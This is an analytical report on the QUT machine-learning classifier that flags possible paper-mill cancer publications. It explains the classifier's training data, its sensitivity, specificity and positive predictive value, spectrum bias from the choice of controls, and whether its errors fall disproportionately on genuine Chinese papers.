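# The QUT classifier for paper-mill cancer research: its measured accuracy and what a flag means

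## Paper mills, the classifier and the measures of accuracy

A research paper mill is a business that produces fabricated or low-quality manuscripts and sells them, or authorship of them, to researchers who need publications. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, described a computer program that flags cancer papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those of retracted paper-mill articles. It flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, or 9.87%. The reliability of that figure depends on how often the program errs and on which kinds of paper.

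### What paper mills sell

Some of the trade is public. Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026), in *BuyTheBy*, collected 18,710 advertisements that seven such businesses had posted on their own websites or on the messaging app Telegram. Most offer a place in an article's author list, with higher prices for earlier places. The median asking price was 788 US dollars for the first author's place, 570 for the third and 420 for the fifth, and individual first-author places ranged from 57 to 5,631 dollars. Some sellers name the target journal, while others give only its approximate rank in an index such as Scopus. One business, apparently based in India, also sold textbook authorship and places on patents. The figures describe these seven businesses better than they describe the market, because Richardson and colleagues chose the sellers partly for how easily their advertisements could be collected,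 and an asking price does not show that a place was sold.

Mills appear to offer much more than authorship. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022) reviews reports of mills selling datasets for clients to insert into their own manuscripts, and whole manuscripts for an existing team to sign. Mill staff may also submit the manuscript, sometimes to several journals at once, and give journals false names and contact details for suggested reviewers. The likely buyers are academics, students and clinicians who lack the time, facilities or training for the research their employers demand, such as hospital doctors with publication quotas.

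Much of this is allegation or inference, because mills hide what they do. Byrne, Abalkina and colleagues (2024) complained in *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* that researchers still knew very little about how mills operate. They cited an estimate, too wide to be of much use, that mills had produced between 2% and 46% of the manuscripts that journals received from 2019 to 2021.

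### Templates, and why molecular cancer research is exposed

A mill makes more money the faster it can produce plausible manuscripts, and the fastest way to write a new one is probably to change the gene and the tumour in an old one. The classifier is based on the idea that if mills use stock sentences with gaps for the technical terms, those sentences should leave traces that a program can detect.

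There is some direct evidence for templates. According to the 2022 review, in 2017 Byrne and Labbé found strikingly similar papers, each on the effect of suppressing a single human gene in cancer cells. Many contained the same mistake, a control reagent that should have matched no human gene but matched one. Journal editors have since described suspect manuscripts that had the same structure but came from authors with no visible connection to one another.

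In *The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA*, Lou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the pattern on a larger scale, in research on RNA that cells do not translate into protein. They used a map of the biomedical literature that places papers with similar abstracts close together. Journals had retracted 6.1% of the field's 30,339 papers in the map's cancer region, compared with 1.92% of papers in the field as a whole. One small patch of that region held 452 papers, of which 340 had titles in a few set formats and 416 had "osteosarcoma" (a bone cancer) in the title. Journals had retracted 13.5% of the 296 papers in the patch whose titles used the most common format.

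A set format alone is weak evidence, though. On the same map, Lou and colleagues found 6,330 papers that shared a different title format, and journals had retracted only three of them. Honest scientists also write to formula, so a useful classifier has to distinguish the formulas associated with mills from those that are customary in a field.

Byrne and colleagues say paper mills target research on genes in cancer partly because it is easy to fake. An experiment on one gene yields a small dataset, which a person can invent with basic text and image software, whereas faking data on the whole genome may take as much effort as collecting it. The field also offers many possible topics, because a writer can pair each of about 40,000 human genes with many kinds of cancer and reuse the same few laboratory techniques for every pairing. Scancar and colleagues also cite strong pressure to publish and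 a shortage of qualified reviewers.

The retraction record fits this account. In March 2022 Byrne's team found 204 retraction notices for cancer papers that mentioned a paper mill, an undisclosed third party or the sale of the article, and 167 of the retracted papers (82%) named human genes in their titles. But 151 of the 204 notices belonged to mass retractions, so a few investigations may have shaped the pattern. The count also includes only papers that publishers caught.

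### The study and its definition of a flag

Catching these papers one at a time is slow. *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (2026), a BMJ editorial on the study, attributes this partly to the fact that the papers are scattered across many journals and readers usually examine each on its own. A program that needs only the title and abstract can go through millions of papers.

Baptiste Scancar, Jennifer Byrne, David Causeur and Adrian Barnett built such a program. The four work in Rennes, Sydney and Brisbane, where Barnett is a statistician at Queensland University of Technology (QUT). Byrne helped to find the near-identical gene papers in 2017. The team first posted the analysis in 2025 on bioRxiv, a server for manuscripts not yet peer reviewed, according to a *Nature* news report excerpted in Briefly's *Low quality papers are flooding the cancer literature*. Retraction Watch, a group that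 tracks retractions, linked to the finding on 6 September of that year in its weekly digest, *Weekend reads* (2025). The BMJ published the study on 29 January 2026.

The study aimed to test whether a classifier can tell the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles from those of presumably genuine cancer papers. It also aimed to run the classifier over the cancer literature and count the flagged papers by year, country, publisher and type of cancer. The team could count the classifier's mistakes in the test because every paper in it was labelled. Nearly all of the 2.6 million papers they screened had no label, so the error rates have to come from the test.

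Scancar and colleagues use "flagged" to mean that a paper's title and abstract are textually similar to retracted papers tagged "paper mill" in Retraction Watch's database. They write: "Flagging is a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct." Some summaries of the work have made a stronger claim. For example, the digest from Retraction Watch described a model that flags almost 10 percent of the cancer literature "as being paper mill papers".

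### How a text becomes a flag

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes after training on examples that people have labelled. Email spam filters are a familiar example, and Barnett compared the team's classifier to one in a statement from QUT (2026). During training, the program adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its output agrees with the labels as often as possible, so nobody has to write a list of suspicious phrases. The team used BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, and trained it further on the titles and abstracts of cancer papers.

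The trained model gives each new piece of text a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that more closely resembles the paper-mill examples. BERT can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so Scancar and colleagues ran it on one sentence at a time and averaged the sentence scores over the title and abstract. For example, if a title and a very short abstract make four sentences with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the average is 0.7.

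The program flags a paper when its score reaches a chosen value, called the probability threshold. It flags a paper with a score of 0.7 if the threshold is 0.6, but not if it is 0.8. A score of 0.7 does not mean there is a 70% chance that a mill wrote the paper, because half of the training examples were paper-mill articles, a far larger share than anyone expects in the literature at large, and the team had not calibrated the scores by adjusting them to match observed frequencies. The team mentions calibration as a possible improvement.

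Raising the threshold removes flags from some genuine papers, which reduces false alarms, but also from some paper-mill products, which the program then misses. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. This trade-off would disappear only if every paper-mill product scored higher than every genuine paper, but in practice their scores overlap. Scancar and colleagues set their threshold to keep false alarms low and accepted that the program would miss more paper-mill products.

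### Counting the errors

A hypothetical test shows how the usual measures work. It includes 100 cases, which are papers labelled as paper-mill products, and 100 controls, which are papers presumed genuine. The classifier may or may not flag a paper of either kind, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
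| Controls | 10 (false positives) | 90 (true negatives) | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of cases that the classifier flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of controls that it leaves unflagged: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of genuine papers that it flags: 10 out of 100, or 10%. It always equals one minus specificity.
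- Accuracy is the share of all test papers that it classifies correctly: 80 plus 90 out of 200, or 85%.

When a test has as many cases as controls, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it does not show which kind of error is more common. If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity were swapped, its accuracy would still be 85%, but it would flag twice as many genuine papers. The measures are easy to confuse. According to the QUT statement, the model "correctly identified suspicious papers 91 per cent of the time". That wording describes sensitivity, but 91% was the accuracy in one of the team's tests, and the sensitivity in that test was 87%.

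Sensitivity and specificity give the likelihood of a flag when we already know whether a paper came from a paper mill. Someone looking at a flagged paper doesn't know that, and needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged papers that are paper-mill products. In the invented test, it is 80 out of 90, or 89%.

Now keep the classifier and the threshold exactly as they are and change the mix to 10 cases and 190 controls. The prevalence, meaning the true share of paper-mill products in a body of papers, drops from 50% to 5%. At the same rates of error the expected result is this:

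| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Controls | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Sensitivity is still 80% (8 out of 10) and specificity 90% (171 out of 190), but the positive predictive value has fallen to about 30% (8 out of 27) because the 19 genuine papers wrongly flagged now outnumber all 10 cases. Accuracy has risen to 89.5%, although a program that never flagged anything would reach 95%.

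The same calculation works for any mix:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the second mix this is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), which again gives about 30%.

The example also shows why a team that wants to screen a whole literature would choose a strict threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 60% of cases and flags 2% of controls. Among the 10 cases and 190 controls, it would flag 6 cases and, on average, about 4 controls. The positive predictive value would roughly double, to about 61%, but the classifier would miss two more of the ten paper-mill products.

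All of this assumes that the 190 controls are the same sort of paper as the original 100. Sensitivity and specificity depend on what the papers in each group are like, not on how many there are. Genuine papers written in a style closer to the mills' would have a higher false positive rate, and a test that left them out would not reveal it. Scancar and colleagues could measure sensitivity and specificity on papers they had labelled, but nobody knows the prevalence, which is the true share of paper-mill products in the cancer literature.

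## How the classifier was trained and tested on labelled papers

To train and test the classifier, Scancar and colleagues needed two groups of cancer papers, one from paper mills and one of genuine research. They had to assemble both from indirect evidence, because mills don't publish lists of the papers they produce and nobody certifies ordinary papers as genuine.

Every paper in both groups came from PubMed, a free index of biomedical research. The team downloaded its more than 38 million entries in March 2025 and kept English-language research articles from 1999 to 2024 with a cancer term, such as "glioma" or "metastatic", in the title or abstract. The team later screened this same collection. It left out literature reviews and clinical trials because it expected mills to use different templates for them, so the test results don't cover those papers.

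### Cases from the retraction record

The team took its training cases from the Retraction Watch database, which held 64,457 retractions in June 2025. It removed papers missing from PubMed and entries that were not retractions, such as corrections. That left 5,657 retracted papers with "Paper Mill" among the listed reasons, of which 2,270 were in the cancer collection. The team dropped 68 of these because a retraction notice had replaced the original text. A program could have learned to recognise the wording of the notice, which would have inflated the results. The remaining 2,202 papers became the cases.

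The evidence behind the tag varies. Under its user guide's wording from February 2025, Retraction Watch may apply the tag when a journal, publisher or institution has stated that a paper came from a mill, or when the paper is on a list of mill papers. It may also apply the tag when it has itself found several signs of a mill. When Retraction Watch introduced the tag in February 2021, the tag covered papers "believed or known" to be mill products.

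Scancar and colleagues describe the tag a little more narrowly, as the staff's interpretation of a publisher's notice, and note that publishers have no uniform way of investigating fraud. One publisher might trace the sale of a manuscript while another notices only that a batch of papers looks alike, and both sets of papers could get the same tag. Where a publisher acted mainly on resemblance, a classifier that detects the same resemblance partly repeats the publisher's judgement, so its agreement with the label is weak evidence that a mill was involved.

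The cases also depend on which publishers have retracted their paper-mill papers. Journals retracted 246 papers for links to paper mills in 2020 and 6,782 in 2023, according to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026), which describes retractions coming in waves within journals and special issues. Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers over two years after it bought the publisher Hindawi. It is the most common publisher among the team's cases, followed by Spandidos and Informa.

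The cases date from 2007 to 2024, with a peak in 2022. Their titles often mention lung cancer, microRNA or long non-coding RNA. The team expects the classifier to detect the kinds of mill paper in this collection rather than mill papers in general.

### Cases from image experts

To test whether the classifier also works on papers from a different source, which other people had identified in other ways, the team took 3,094 further cases from lists by image-integrity experts, who search published figures for signs of manipulation. Anonymous contributors to PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, had gathered these lists into one spreadsheet. The team removed every paper that was also in its Retraction Watch set and used the rest only for the final test. These cases peak in 2019 and 2020, and their most common publisher is Springer Nature.

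These lists are useful because experts chose the papers for their suspicious images, while the classifier uses only text. If the classifier flags most of the listed papers, then suspicious wording and suspicious images tend to occur together, as one would expect if a single business had produced both.

Image manipulation does not prove that a paper came from a mill, because researchers can also reuse a picture on their own to cover for a failed experiment. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the experts' methods and openness may vary.

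The two sources of cases may also be less independent than they appear. The team calls the experts' set "entirely independent from Retraction Watch", and no paper appears in both sets. However, Retraction Watch accepts a paper's presence on a list of mill papers as grounds for its tag, so some of its labels may come from the same group of volunteers. People who hunt for mill papers may also start with titles that look familiar. In that case, they selected papers partly by their text before anyone examined the images.

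### Controls from elite journals and low-risk countries

The team matched its 2,202 training cases with 2,202 controls. It chose them from places where it expected to find very few mill products:

| Group of controls | Share | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by researchers at Chinese institutions in *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal* | 5% (101 papers) | To keep the classifier from treating Chinese authors' English as a sign of a mill |
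| The most cited cancer papers from Taiwan | 28% (600 papers) | Taiwan is mainly Mandarin-speaking, but only one of its cancer papers had a recorded paper-mill retraction |
| Random cancer papers from Sweden, Finland and Norway | 33% | These countries had no recorded paper-mill retractions |
| Random papers from the same four journals, by authors in other countries | 33% | The team treated publication in a high-impact journal as a sign of quality |

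The team also looked up every control on PubPeer in June 2025 and removed any paper with a reported problem. This check could only find papers that somebody had already criticised, and a paper without comments may have had no critical readers. Scancar and colleagues write that the controls are "proxies for quality research, not verified genuine papers". The QUT statement describes a test on "verified examples", which is wrong for the controls and overstates how well the cases were verified.

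The team avoided drawing its controls at random from the cancer literature because a random sample would include undetected mill products. If one cancer paper in twenty came from a mill, for example, about 110 of 2,202 random controls would carry the wrong label, and the classifier would be trained to leave similar papers unflagged.

For the external validation, the team used 3,100 controls that had not appeared in training. Like the training controls, they came from institutions in Sweden, Finland and Norway and from the same four journals. The external validation therefore tests the classifier on cases from a new source but with the same kind of control.

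### Training on sentences

The team divided its 4,404 labelled papers into three parts, with almost equal numbers of cases and controls in each:

| Part | Share | Cases | Controls | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% | 1,541 | 1,541 | Adjusting the model's internal numbers |
| Optimisation | 17.5% | 385 | 386 | Choosing the settings for training |
| Internal validation | 12.5% | 276 | 275 | Measuring the errors |

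The team used the optimisation set to choose training settings, such as how much the model adjusts after each mistake, and ran 150 trials to find good ones. The best of the 150 versions will usually score slightly higher on the papers used to choose it than on others, partly by luck, so a fair measurement has to use papers that played no part in the choice.

The team started with the standard public version of BERT, in the form that ignores capital letters. They added a final layer that turns the model's output into a score for one of two classes. They also removed each journal's formatting from the abstracts so that the model could not use it to identify the journal.

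It then cut each title and abstract into sentences and gave every sentence the label of the paper it came from. If a typical abstract has ten sentences, the 3,082 training papers supply roughly 30,000 training examples. Many of these labels are dubious individually. A sentence such as "Lung cancer is a leading cause of death" gets the paper-mill label when it comes from a case and the genuine label when it comes from a control. No single score can match both labels, so training should push the model's score for such sentences towards the middle. Sentences that occur mostly in cases should end up with high scores.

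The following example uses an invented paper and invented scores.

| Part of the text | Score |
|---|---|
| Title: Gene X promotes the growth of gastric cancer cells | 0.95 |
| Gastric cancer is a common cause of death. | 0.55 |
| The role of gene X in gastric cancer remains unclear. | 0.85 |
| We measured gene X in 60 tumours and in nearby healthy tissue. | 0.70 |
| Suppressing gene X slowed the growth of the cells. | 0.90 |
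| Two patients with an inherited form of the disease had no detectable gene X. | 0.45 |
| Gene X may be a new target for treatment. | 0.90 |
| **Average** | **0.76** |

With a threshold of 0.7, the program would flag this paper. If the writer rephrased the title and the last sentence so that each scored 0.5, the average would drop to 0.64 and the program would not flag it. The program flags papers whose text is suspicious more or less throughout. A single very suspicious sentence has little effect, because one score of 1.0 and six of 0.5 average only 0.57.

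Averaging also discards any information about how the sentences fit together. Scancar and colleagues mention poor coherence between sections as a common feature of mill papers, but a program that scores one sentence at a time can't detect that a conclusion doesn't follow from the results. The team tried feeding the sentence scores into a second statistical model that took their order into account, and dropped it because it performed no better than the simple average. That experiment tested only whether the position of the high scores matters, not whether the abstract makes sense as a whole.

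The team compared BERT with five related models. BioBERT and PubMedBERT were trained on biomedical text, Longformer and Clinical Longformer can process longer passages, and RoBERTa is a variant of BERT with a different training procedure. The team says it chose BERT because it performed well and needed relatively little computing power, and gives the detailed comparison in a supplement. It also says that it tried only a limited set of configurations and that a method needing less computing power might work as well. A comparison with a very simple method, such as a program that counts words, would have helped show how much of the result comes from vocabulary alone.

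The main text describes the threshold only as one that prioritises specificity. It doesn't give the threshold's value or identify the papers the team used to choose it. If the team used the optimisation papers, the validation results are a fair measure of the classifier's accuracy on papers of these kinds. If it tried several thresholds on the validation papers and kept the best, the results somewhat overstate that accuracy.

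### The results on both test sets

The study reports the counts and percentages below. It gives no confidence intervals, so this report calculates those in the table from the published counts using Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. Each interval gives the approximate range of true rates compatible with the observed count.

| | Internal validation | 95% interval (computed here) | External validation | 95% interval (computed here) |
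|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 239/276 (87%) | 82.1–90.1% | 2,698/3,094 (87%) | 86.0–88.3% |
| Specificity | 263/275 (96%) | 92.5–97.5% | 3,073/3,100 (99%) | 98.7–99.4% |
| Accuracy | 502/551 (91%) | 88.4–93.2% | 5,771/6,194 (93%) | 92.5–93.8% |

Scancar and colleagues give a weak reason for not computing intervals, which is that they estimated performance on fixed validation sets. A fixed set is only one sample of the papers the team might have used, and in a group of 275 controls, a few more or fewer false positives would noticeably change the rate. The internal validation found 12 false positives among those 275, a rate of 4.4%, but a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5% would fit that count. The external validation found 27 among 3,100 controls, or 0.9%, with an interval from 0.6% to 1.3%. The two ranges don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, and the different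 mix of controls is a more plausible one.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. They don't account for wrong labels or for differences between the controls and the wider literature.

In its statement, QUT confused accuracy with sensitivity. If the model had caught 91% of suspicious papers, it would have missed about 25 of the 276 in the internal validation, but it missed 37.

The results are good evidence that the titles and abstracts of the two groups differ a great deal, since random guessing would have been right about half the time. Sensitivity was still 87% on the experts' cases, which tend to be older and come from a different mix of publishers, although Wiley and Spandidos are prominent in both sets. If the model had only memorised quirks of the Hindawi retractions, it should have done much worse on these cases.

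The internal validation is the easier of the two tests. The team made sure that no paper was split between training and testing, which matters when a model learns from single sentences, but it describes no step to keep papers from the same mill, journal or template in the same set. Suppose one mill had written 40 of the cases from a single template. Splitting them in the team's proportions would put 28 in training, 7 in optimisation and 5 in internal validation, so the model would have trained on 28 papers closely resembling the five it was tested on.

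Holding back whole journals would be a stricter test, as would training on older retractions and testing on later ones. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* took the second approach with a different warning sign, a paper's citation links to retracted work. It used only the retractions known at the start and compared the results with retractions issued from February 2024 to October 2026. Testing the QUT classifier this way would also show how quickly it goes out of date as mills change their templates. The external validation can't show that because its cases tend to be older than the training cases.

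### Which cases the classifier missed

Across both validation sets, the classifier wrongly flagged 39 of 3,375 controls and missed 433 of 3,370 cases. The authors consider 39 false positives too few to reveal any general pattern. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because a reader with a flagged paper would most like to know which kinds of genuine paper are wrongly flagged.

Papers from 2014 make up 12% of the missed cases but only 3% of all the test papers. Those rounded percentages imply that the classifier missed at least a fifth of the cases from 2014, compared with 13% of cases overall. Papers from 2015 were also more common among the missed cases, at 13% against 5% of all the test papers. The share of cases the classifier caught, 87% overall, therefore varied somewhat by year, most likely because the training set has relatively few papers in the style mills used at that time.

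Gastric, liver, colorectal and lung cancer each made up about 4 percentage points more of the missed cases than of the whole test set. This difference probably means less than it seems to, because the test set also includes controls, and cases are concentrated in these cancers to begin with. Missed cases should therefore be concentrated there too. It would be more useful to compare missed cases with detected cases.

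Wrong labels could also shift the figures. Suppose that 155 of the 3,094 external cases, or 5%, did not come from a mill. If the classifier left all 155 unflagged, its true sensitivity would be 2,698 out of 2,939, or 92%, and the published figure would be too low. If it flagged all 155, its true sensitivity would be 86.5%, close to the published figure. But 155 of the published successes would then be false alarms, nearly six times the 27 reported. The published specificity would not reflect these errors, because it is calculated only from the controls.

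### Clear cases against elite controls

The hardest papers for this classifier are probably honest but formulaic studies of one gene in one cancer, written by a hospital team and published in a middling journal. Given the choice of controls, the test probably included few of them. A paper in *Cell* is easy to tell apart from a typical mill product, so a classifier that does this reliably may still misclassify more ordinary papers.

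Medical researchers call the same problem spectrum bias when it occurs in studies of tests for disease. It arises when a study recruits patients and healthy controls separately. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity. In practice, doctors use the test on people between these extremes, many of whom have another condition with similar symptoms.

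The radiology article cites a 1999 review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies of diagnostic tests. In that review, studies with separately recruited patients and controls overestimated performance about threefold, compared with studies that recruited a single group of people from ordinary practice. The threefold figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both kinds of error in one number:

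diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

The diagnostic odds ratio for the internal validation is (239 ÷ 37) × (263 ÷ 12), or about 142. If the true value were a third of that, about 47, and sensitivity stayed at 87%, specificity would fall from 96% to about 88%, and the classifier would flag 12% of genuine papers instead of 4.4%. For the external validation, the same reduction would lower specificity from 99% to about 97% and raise the false positive rate from 0.9% to 2.6%.

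Nobody has shown that a factor from medical tests applies to a text classifier, and the size of the effect varies a lot even among medical tests. But the calculation shows how sensitive the results are to the choice of controls. When false positives are rare, a small drop in specificity can triple the number of genuine papers flagged.

The comparison with medicine is also inexact because about a third of the training controls were random papers from three Nordic countries. The external validation also included random papers from those countries. These papers presumably include plenty of unremarkable research, so only some of the controls can fairly be called "elite". The high specificity is therefore decent evidence that the classifier rarely flags ordinary Nordic cancer research, but much weaker evidence about countries, topics and journals where honest papers more closely resemble the cases.

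*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* raises the same concern in medicine. Researchers who pick controls from routine medical records may include people from a different clinical domain, whom no doctor had suspected of having the disease. The article recommends drawing patients and controls from one defined group of people suspected of having the disease. It also notes that sampling the two groups separately can't give the positive predictive value, which is the probability of disease after a positive result.

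A difference in topic between the cases and the controls could make the test results misleading. The team chose its controls by journal, country and citations, and describes no attempt to match them to the cases by topic or year. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of the cases but only 3% of the controls mentioned microRNA or long non-coding RNA. A program that flagged every paper with one of those terms would have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97% without detecting any sign of a paper mill. It would also flag every genuine paper that used those terms. The real classifier almost certainly uses more than a few keywords, but the test doesn't show how much of its success comes from topic, and the team says it can't directly identify the features BERT relies on.

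A better comparison would pair each mill paper with a genuine one on the same kind of gene and cancer, from the same year and a similar journal. The program then couldn't use the topic to tell them apart and would have to rely on how the papers were written.

The cases also have a spectrum problem, because every one is a paper that somebody caught. Mills with better writers or more varied templates are likely to have more products still undetected, and those papers are missing from the test. The classifier also has no obvious way to detect a genuine study whose authors sold a place in the author list, since the sale need not change the abstract. If papers like these are common, the classifier would flag less than 87% of all mill products.

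*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a related objection to testing medical AI systems this way, which is that it uses only two categories when many real cases fall in between. Some research papers could fall in between too. A real laboratory might buy a dataset to complete its own experiment, or pay a company to write up results that are partly genuine. The test counts every paper as either a mill product or genuine, but a reader would have the most trouble judging these intermediate cases.

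Scancar and colleagues had good reason to accept these problems, because random controls would distort the results in the opposite direction. Suppose again that 5% of cancer papers come from mills. Among 275 random controls, about 14 would be mill products, and the classifier would flag about 12 of those. Those flags would be correct, but the test would count them as false positives, and the measured specificity would fall from 96% to about 91%.

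The authors accept that their choice of controls "may enhance contrast between genuine and fabricated texts". They suggest that future researchers manually verify a larger and more varied set of Chinese publications. Checking ordinary papers by hand would avoid both distortions, though it is slow and would still miss a well-made fake. A few hundred carefully checked papers might be enough for a test.

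### A model that outsiders cannot test

Other researchers cannot easily run that test because the team has not released the trained model or its code, to keep people from misusing them to evade detection. The worry is reasonable, since a mill with a copy of the model could score a draft, rewrite the highest-scoring sentences and repeat until the average dropped below the threshold, as in the invented paper about gene X.

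Outsiders have to take the published error rates largely on trust. The underlying data are public, so another group could build a similar classifier from PubMed, the Retraction Watch database and the experts' lists, then try different controls and see how far specificity falls. That would help evaluate the method, but it would not measure the errors of the model that flagged 261,245 papers. Three journals from a major publisher have built that model into their submission systems, but the pilot did not measure those errors either, because the team collected no data during it.

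Independent experts could check the original model without its being released. The list of flagged papers is available on reasonable request to Barnett, so they could take a random sample of flagged and unflagged papers and examine the full text, figures and data without knowing which were which. Their verdicts would sometimes be wrong, but the sample would include the ordinary papers that the published test mostly left out, and the mills would learn nothing about how to avoid being flagged.

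## Whether the errors fall on genuine Chinese papers

Many of the ordinary papers missing from the published test are from China. Of the 2.6 million cancer papers the team screened, 497,672 had a first author at a Chinese institution, which is what "Chinese paper" means below. Honest but formulaic studies are probably hard for the classifier wherever they come from, and those written in a second language may also resemble the training cases in phrasing. If genuine Chinese papers are flagged more often than other genuine papers, their authors bear an unfair burden that the classifier's average error rates don't show.

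The training data create a risk that the model will wrongly flag genuine Chinese papers. Scancar and colleagues report that Chinese institutions are highly represented among the cases, whereas only 101 of the 2,202 controls were Chinese. With 70% of the papers used for training, the training set included roughly 71 Chinese papers labelled as genuine. Assuming that nine in ten of the 1,541 training cases were Chinese, it also included nearly 1,400 labelled as mill products. A program that flagged every paper with signs of Chinese authorship would then have been right about 95% of the time on the Chinese papers in training. The model is not given authors' names or addresses, but an abstract can contain indirect signs, such as a mention of Chinese patients or a phrase that Mandarin speakers often use in English.

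The team chose its Chinese and Taiwanese controls to discourage the model from associating Chinese scientific writing with paper mills. The team concedes that "a residual risk remains", but argues that the pattern of the model's mistakes makes this less worrying.

### The argument from missed papers

Across the team's two validation tests combined, Chinese papers made up 90% of the 433 false negatives but only 47% of all the papers tested. Scancar and colleagues say that because the model missed so many Chinese papers, they are somewhat less concerned that it only identifies Chinese authors' writing style. They say they would be concerned about discrimination if any country were overrepresented among the false positives.

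Chinese style alone is clearly not enough for the classifier to flag a paper, which answers the simplest form of the charge. If it were enough, the classifier would have caught nearly all the Chinese cases, but it missed about 390 of them. It also flagged only 36% of the Chinese papers in the screened literature.

Typical Chinese phrasing could still raise a paper's score. Suppose it adds 0.1 and the threshold is 0.7. A Chinese mill product that would otherwise score 0.5 now scores 0.6, and the classifier still misses it. A genuine Chinese paper that would otherwise score 0.65 now scores 0.75, and the classifier flags it. In this invented example, the classifier is biased against Chinese authors and also misses Chinese mill products.

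The argument also relies on missed mill products, which don't show how often the classifier flags genuine Chinese papers. A classifier could catch 87% of mill products from each country while flagging 12% of genuine Chinese papers and 1% of genuine papers from elsewhere. Its list of missed papers would be the same if both false positive rates were 1%.

### What the 90% should be compared with

The 90% should be compared with the Chinese share of the cases rather than the 47%, because only a case can be a false negative. The 47% covers cases and controls together. Half of the test papers were controls, and the team had chosen most of those from Nordic institutions and four elite journals.

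The article's main text does not give the Chinese share of the cases, but the other figures set an upper limit. The two tests included 6,745 papers, and about 3,170 of them (47%) were Chinese. If all of these were cases, they made up 94% of the 3,370 cases. If the classifier then missed cases at random, about 94% of the misses would be Chinese, so the observed 90% would not be an excess.

Any Chinese papers among the controls would reduce the Chinese share of the cases:

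Chinese share of cases = (3,170 − number of Chinese controls) ÷ 3,370

The share falls to 90% when there are about 137 Chinese controls. Chinese papers were overrepresented among the misses only if there were more Chinese controls than that. The published percentages are rounded, so the true threshold could be from about 90 to 190.

The internal validation probably had about 13 Chinese controls, because 101 of the original 2,202 controls were Chinese and an eighth of all controls went into this test. The external validation drew its controls from Nordic institutions and the same four journals. The team had excluded authors in China when it drew its general training sample from those journals. If it did so again, the external validation had no Chinese controls, and the total across both validations was about 13. But the team did not mention this exclusion when it described the external controls.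 If half of them came from the journals and 8% of that half were Chinese, the total would be about 137.

The conclusion changes with the number of Chinese controls, as these calculations from the rounded percentages show:

| Chinese controls in both tests | Chinese share of cases | Chinese cases missed | Other cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 94% | 12% | 20% |
| 137 | 90% | 13% | 13% |
| 300 | 85% | 14% | 9% |

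In the first row, the classifier missed Chinese cases less often than other cases, the opposite of what the published comparison suggests. The classifier would produce this result if it added points for Chinese style. It would also do so if templates used for Chinese clients were common in its training set and other templates were rare, which would not be a sign of bias against genuine authors. The third row would be mild evidence against added points for Chinese style, but if the journals supplied half of the external controls, nearly one in five of the controls from those journals would have to be Chinese.

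Scancar and colleagues report a P value below 0.001 for the difference by country between the missed papers and the test set as a whole, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the team created most of that difference by choosing controls from outside China, and a classifier with no bias would also have produced a very low P value.

The same correction weakens a finding about publishers. Rapamycin Press published 7% of the missed papers and 3% of all the test papers. If nearly all of its test papers were cases, it published about 6% of the cases, and most of the apparent excess disappears.

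The authors could show whether Chinese papers are overrepresented among the misses by reporting how many of the 3,370 cases are Chinese papers. Even if the excess were large, the false positive rate among genuine Chinese papers would still be unknown.

### Few false positives, but few Chinese controls

The authors also reassure readers that false positives were rare, with a pooled rate of 39 out of 3,375, or 1.2%. This is the right error to examine, but 92% of the controls came from the external validation, so the rate mainly describes Nordic papers and papers in the four journals.

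If only 13 of the controls were Chinese, we can learn very little from them. Even if the classifier flagged none of them, the true false positive rate for genuine Chinese papers could still be as high as 23%, by the same method as the earlier confidence intervals. If it flagged one, Chinese papers would make up 2.6% of the false positives and 0.4% of the controls, so a single paper would make them overrepresented more than sixfold. The authors are right to look for countries that are overrepresented among the false positives, but they could hardly get a clear answer with so few Chinese controls.

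The Chinese controls whose selection the team describes were also unusual because all had appeared in the four elite journals. Papers in these journals tend to report several linked experiments, in English that has probably been revised many times. Even if the classifier rarely flagged these papers by mistake, it could still often wrongly flag short papers that hospital doctors in Henan publish in modest journals.

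The other controls may help a little. The team recorded the country of the first author's institution, not the author's first language, so the papers from Europe and North America probably include some by scientists who grew up in China. Flagging those papers would also have counted as an error, although they also came mostly from elite journals or Nordic institutions.

In the internal validation, the classifier wrongly flagged 12 of 275 genuine papers, a false positive rate of 4.4%. Its accuracy was 91%, but treating the remaining 9% as the false positive rate would overstate how often it flags genuine papers, because most of those errors were paper-mill papers that the classifier missed.

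### A clue in the two specificity figures

That 4.4% is about five times the 0.9% in the external validation. At the external rate, the internal validation would have had two or three false positives instead of 12. Scancar and colleagues pooled the mistakes from the two tests because they considered their characteristics similar, but pooling hides the difference in rates.

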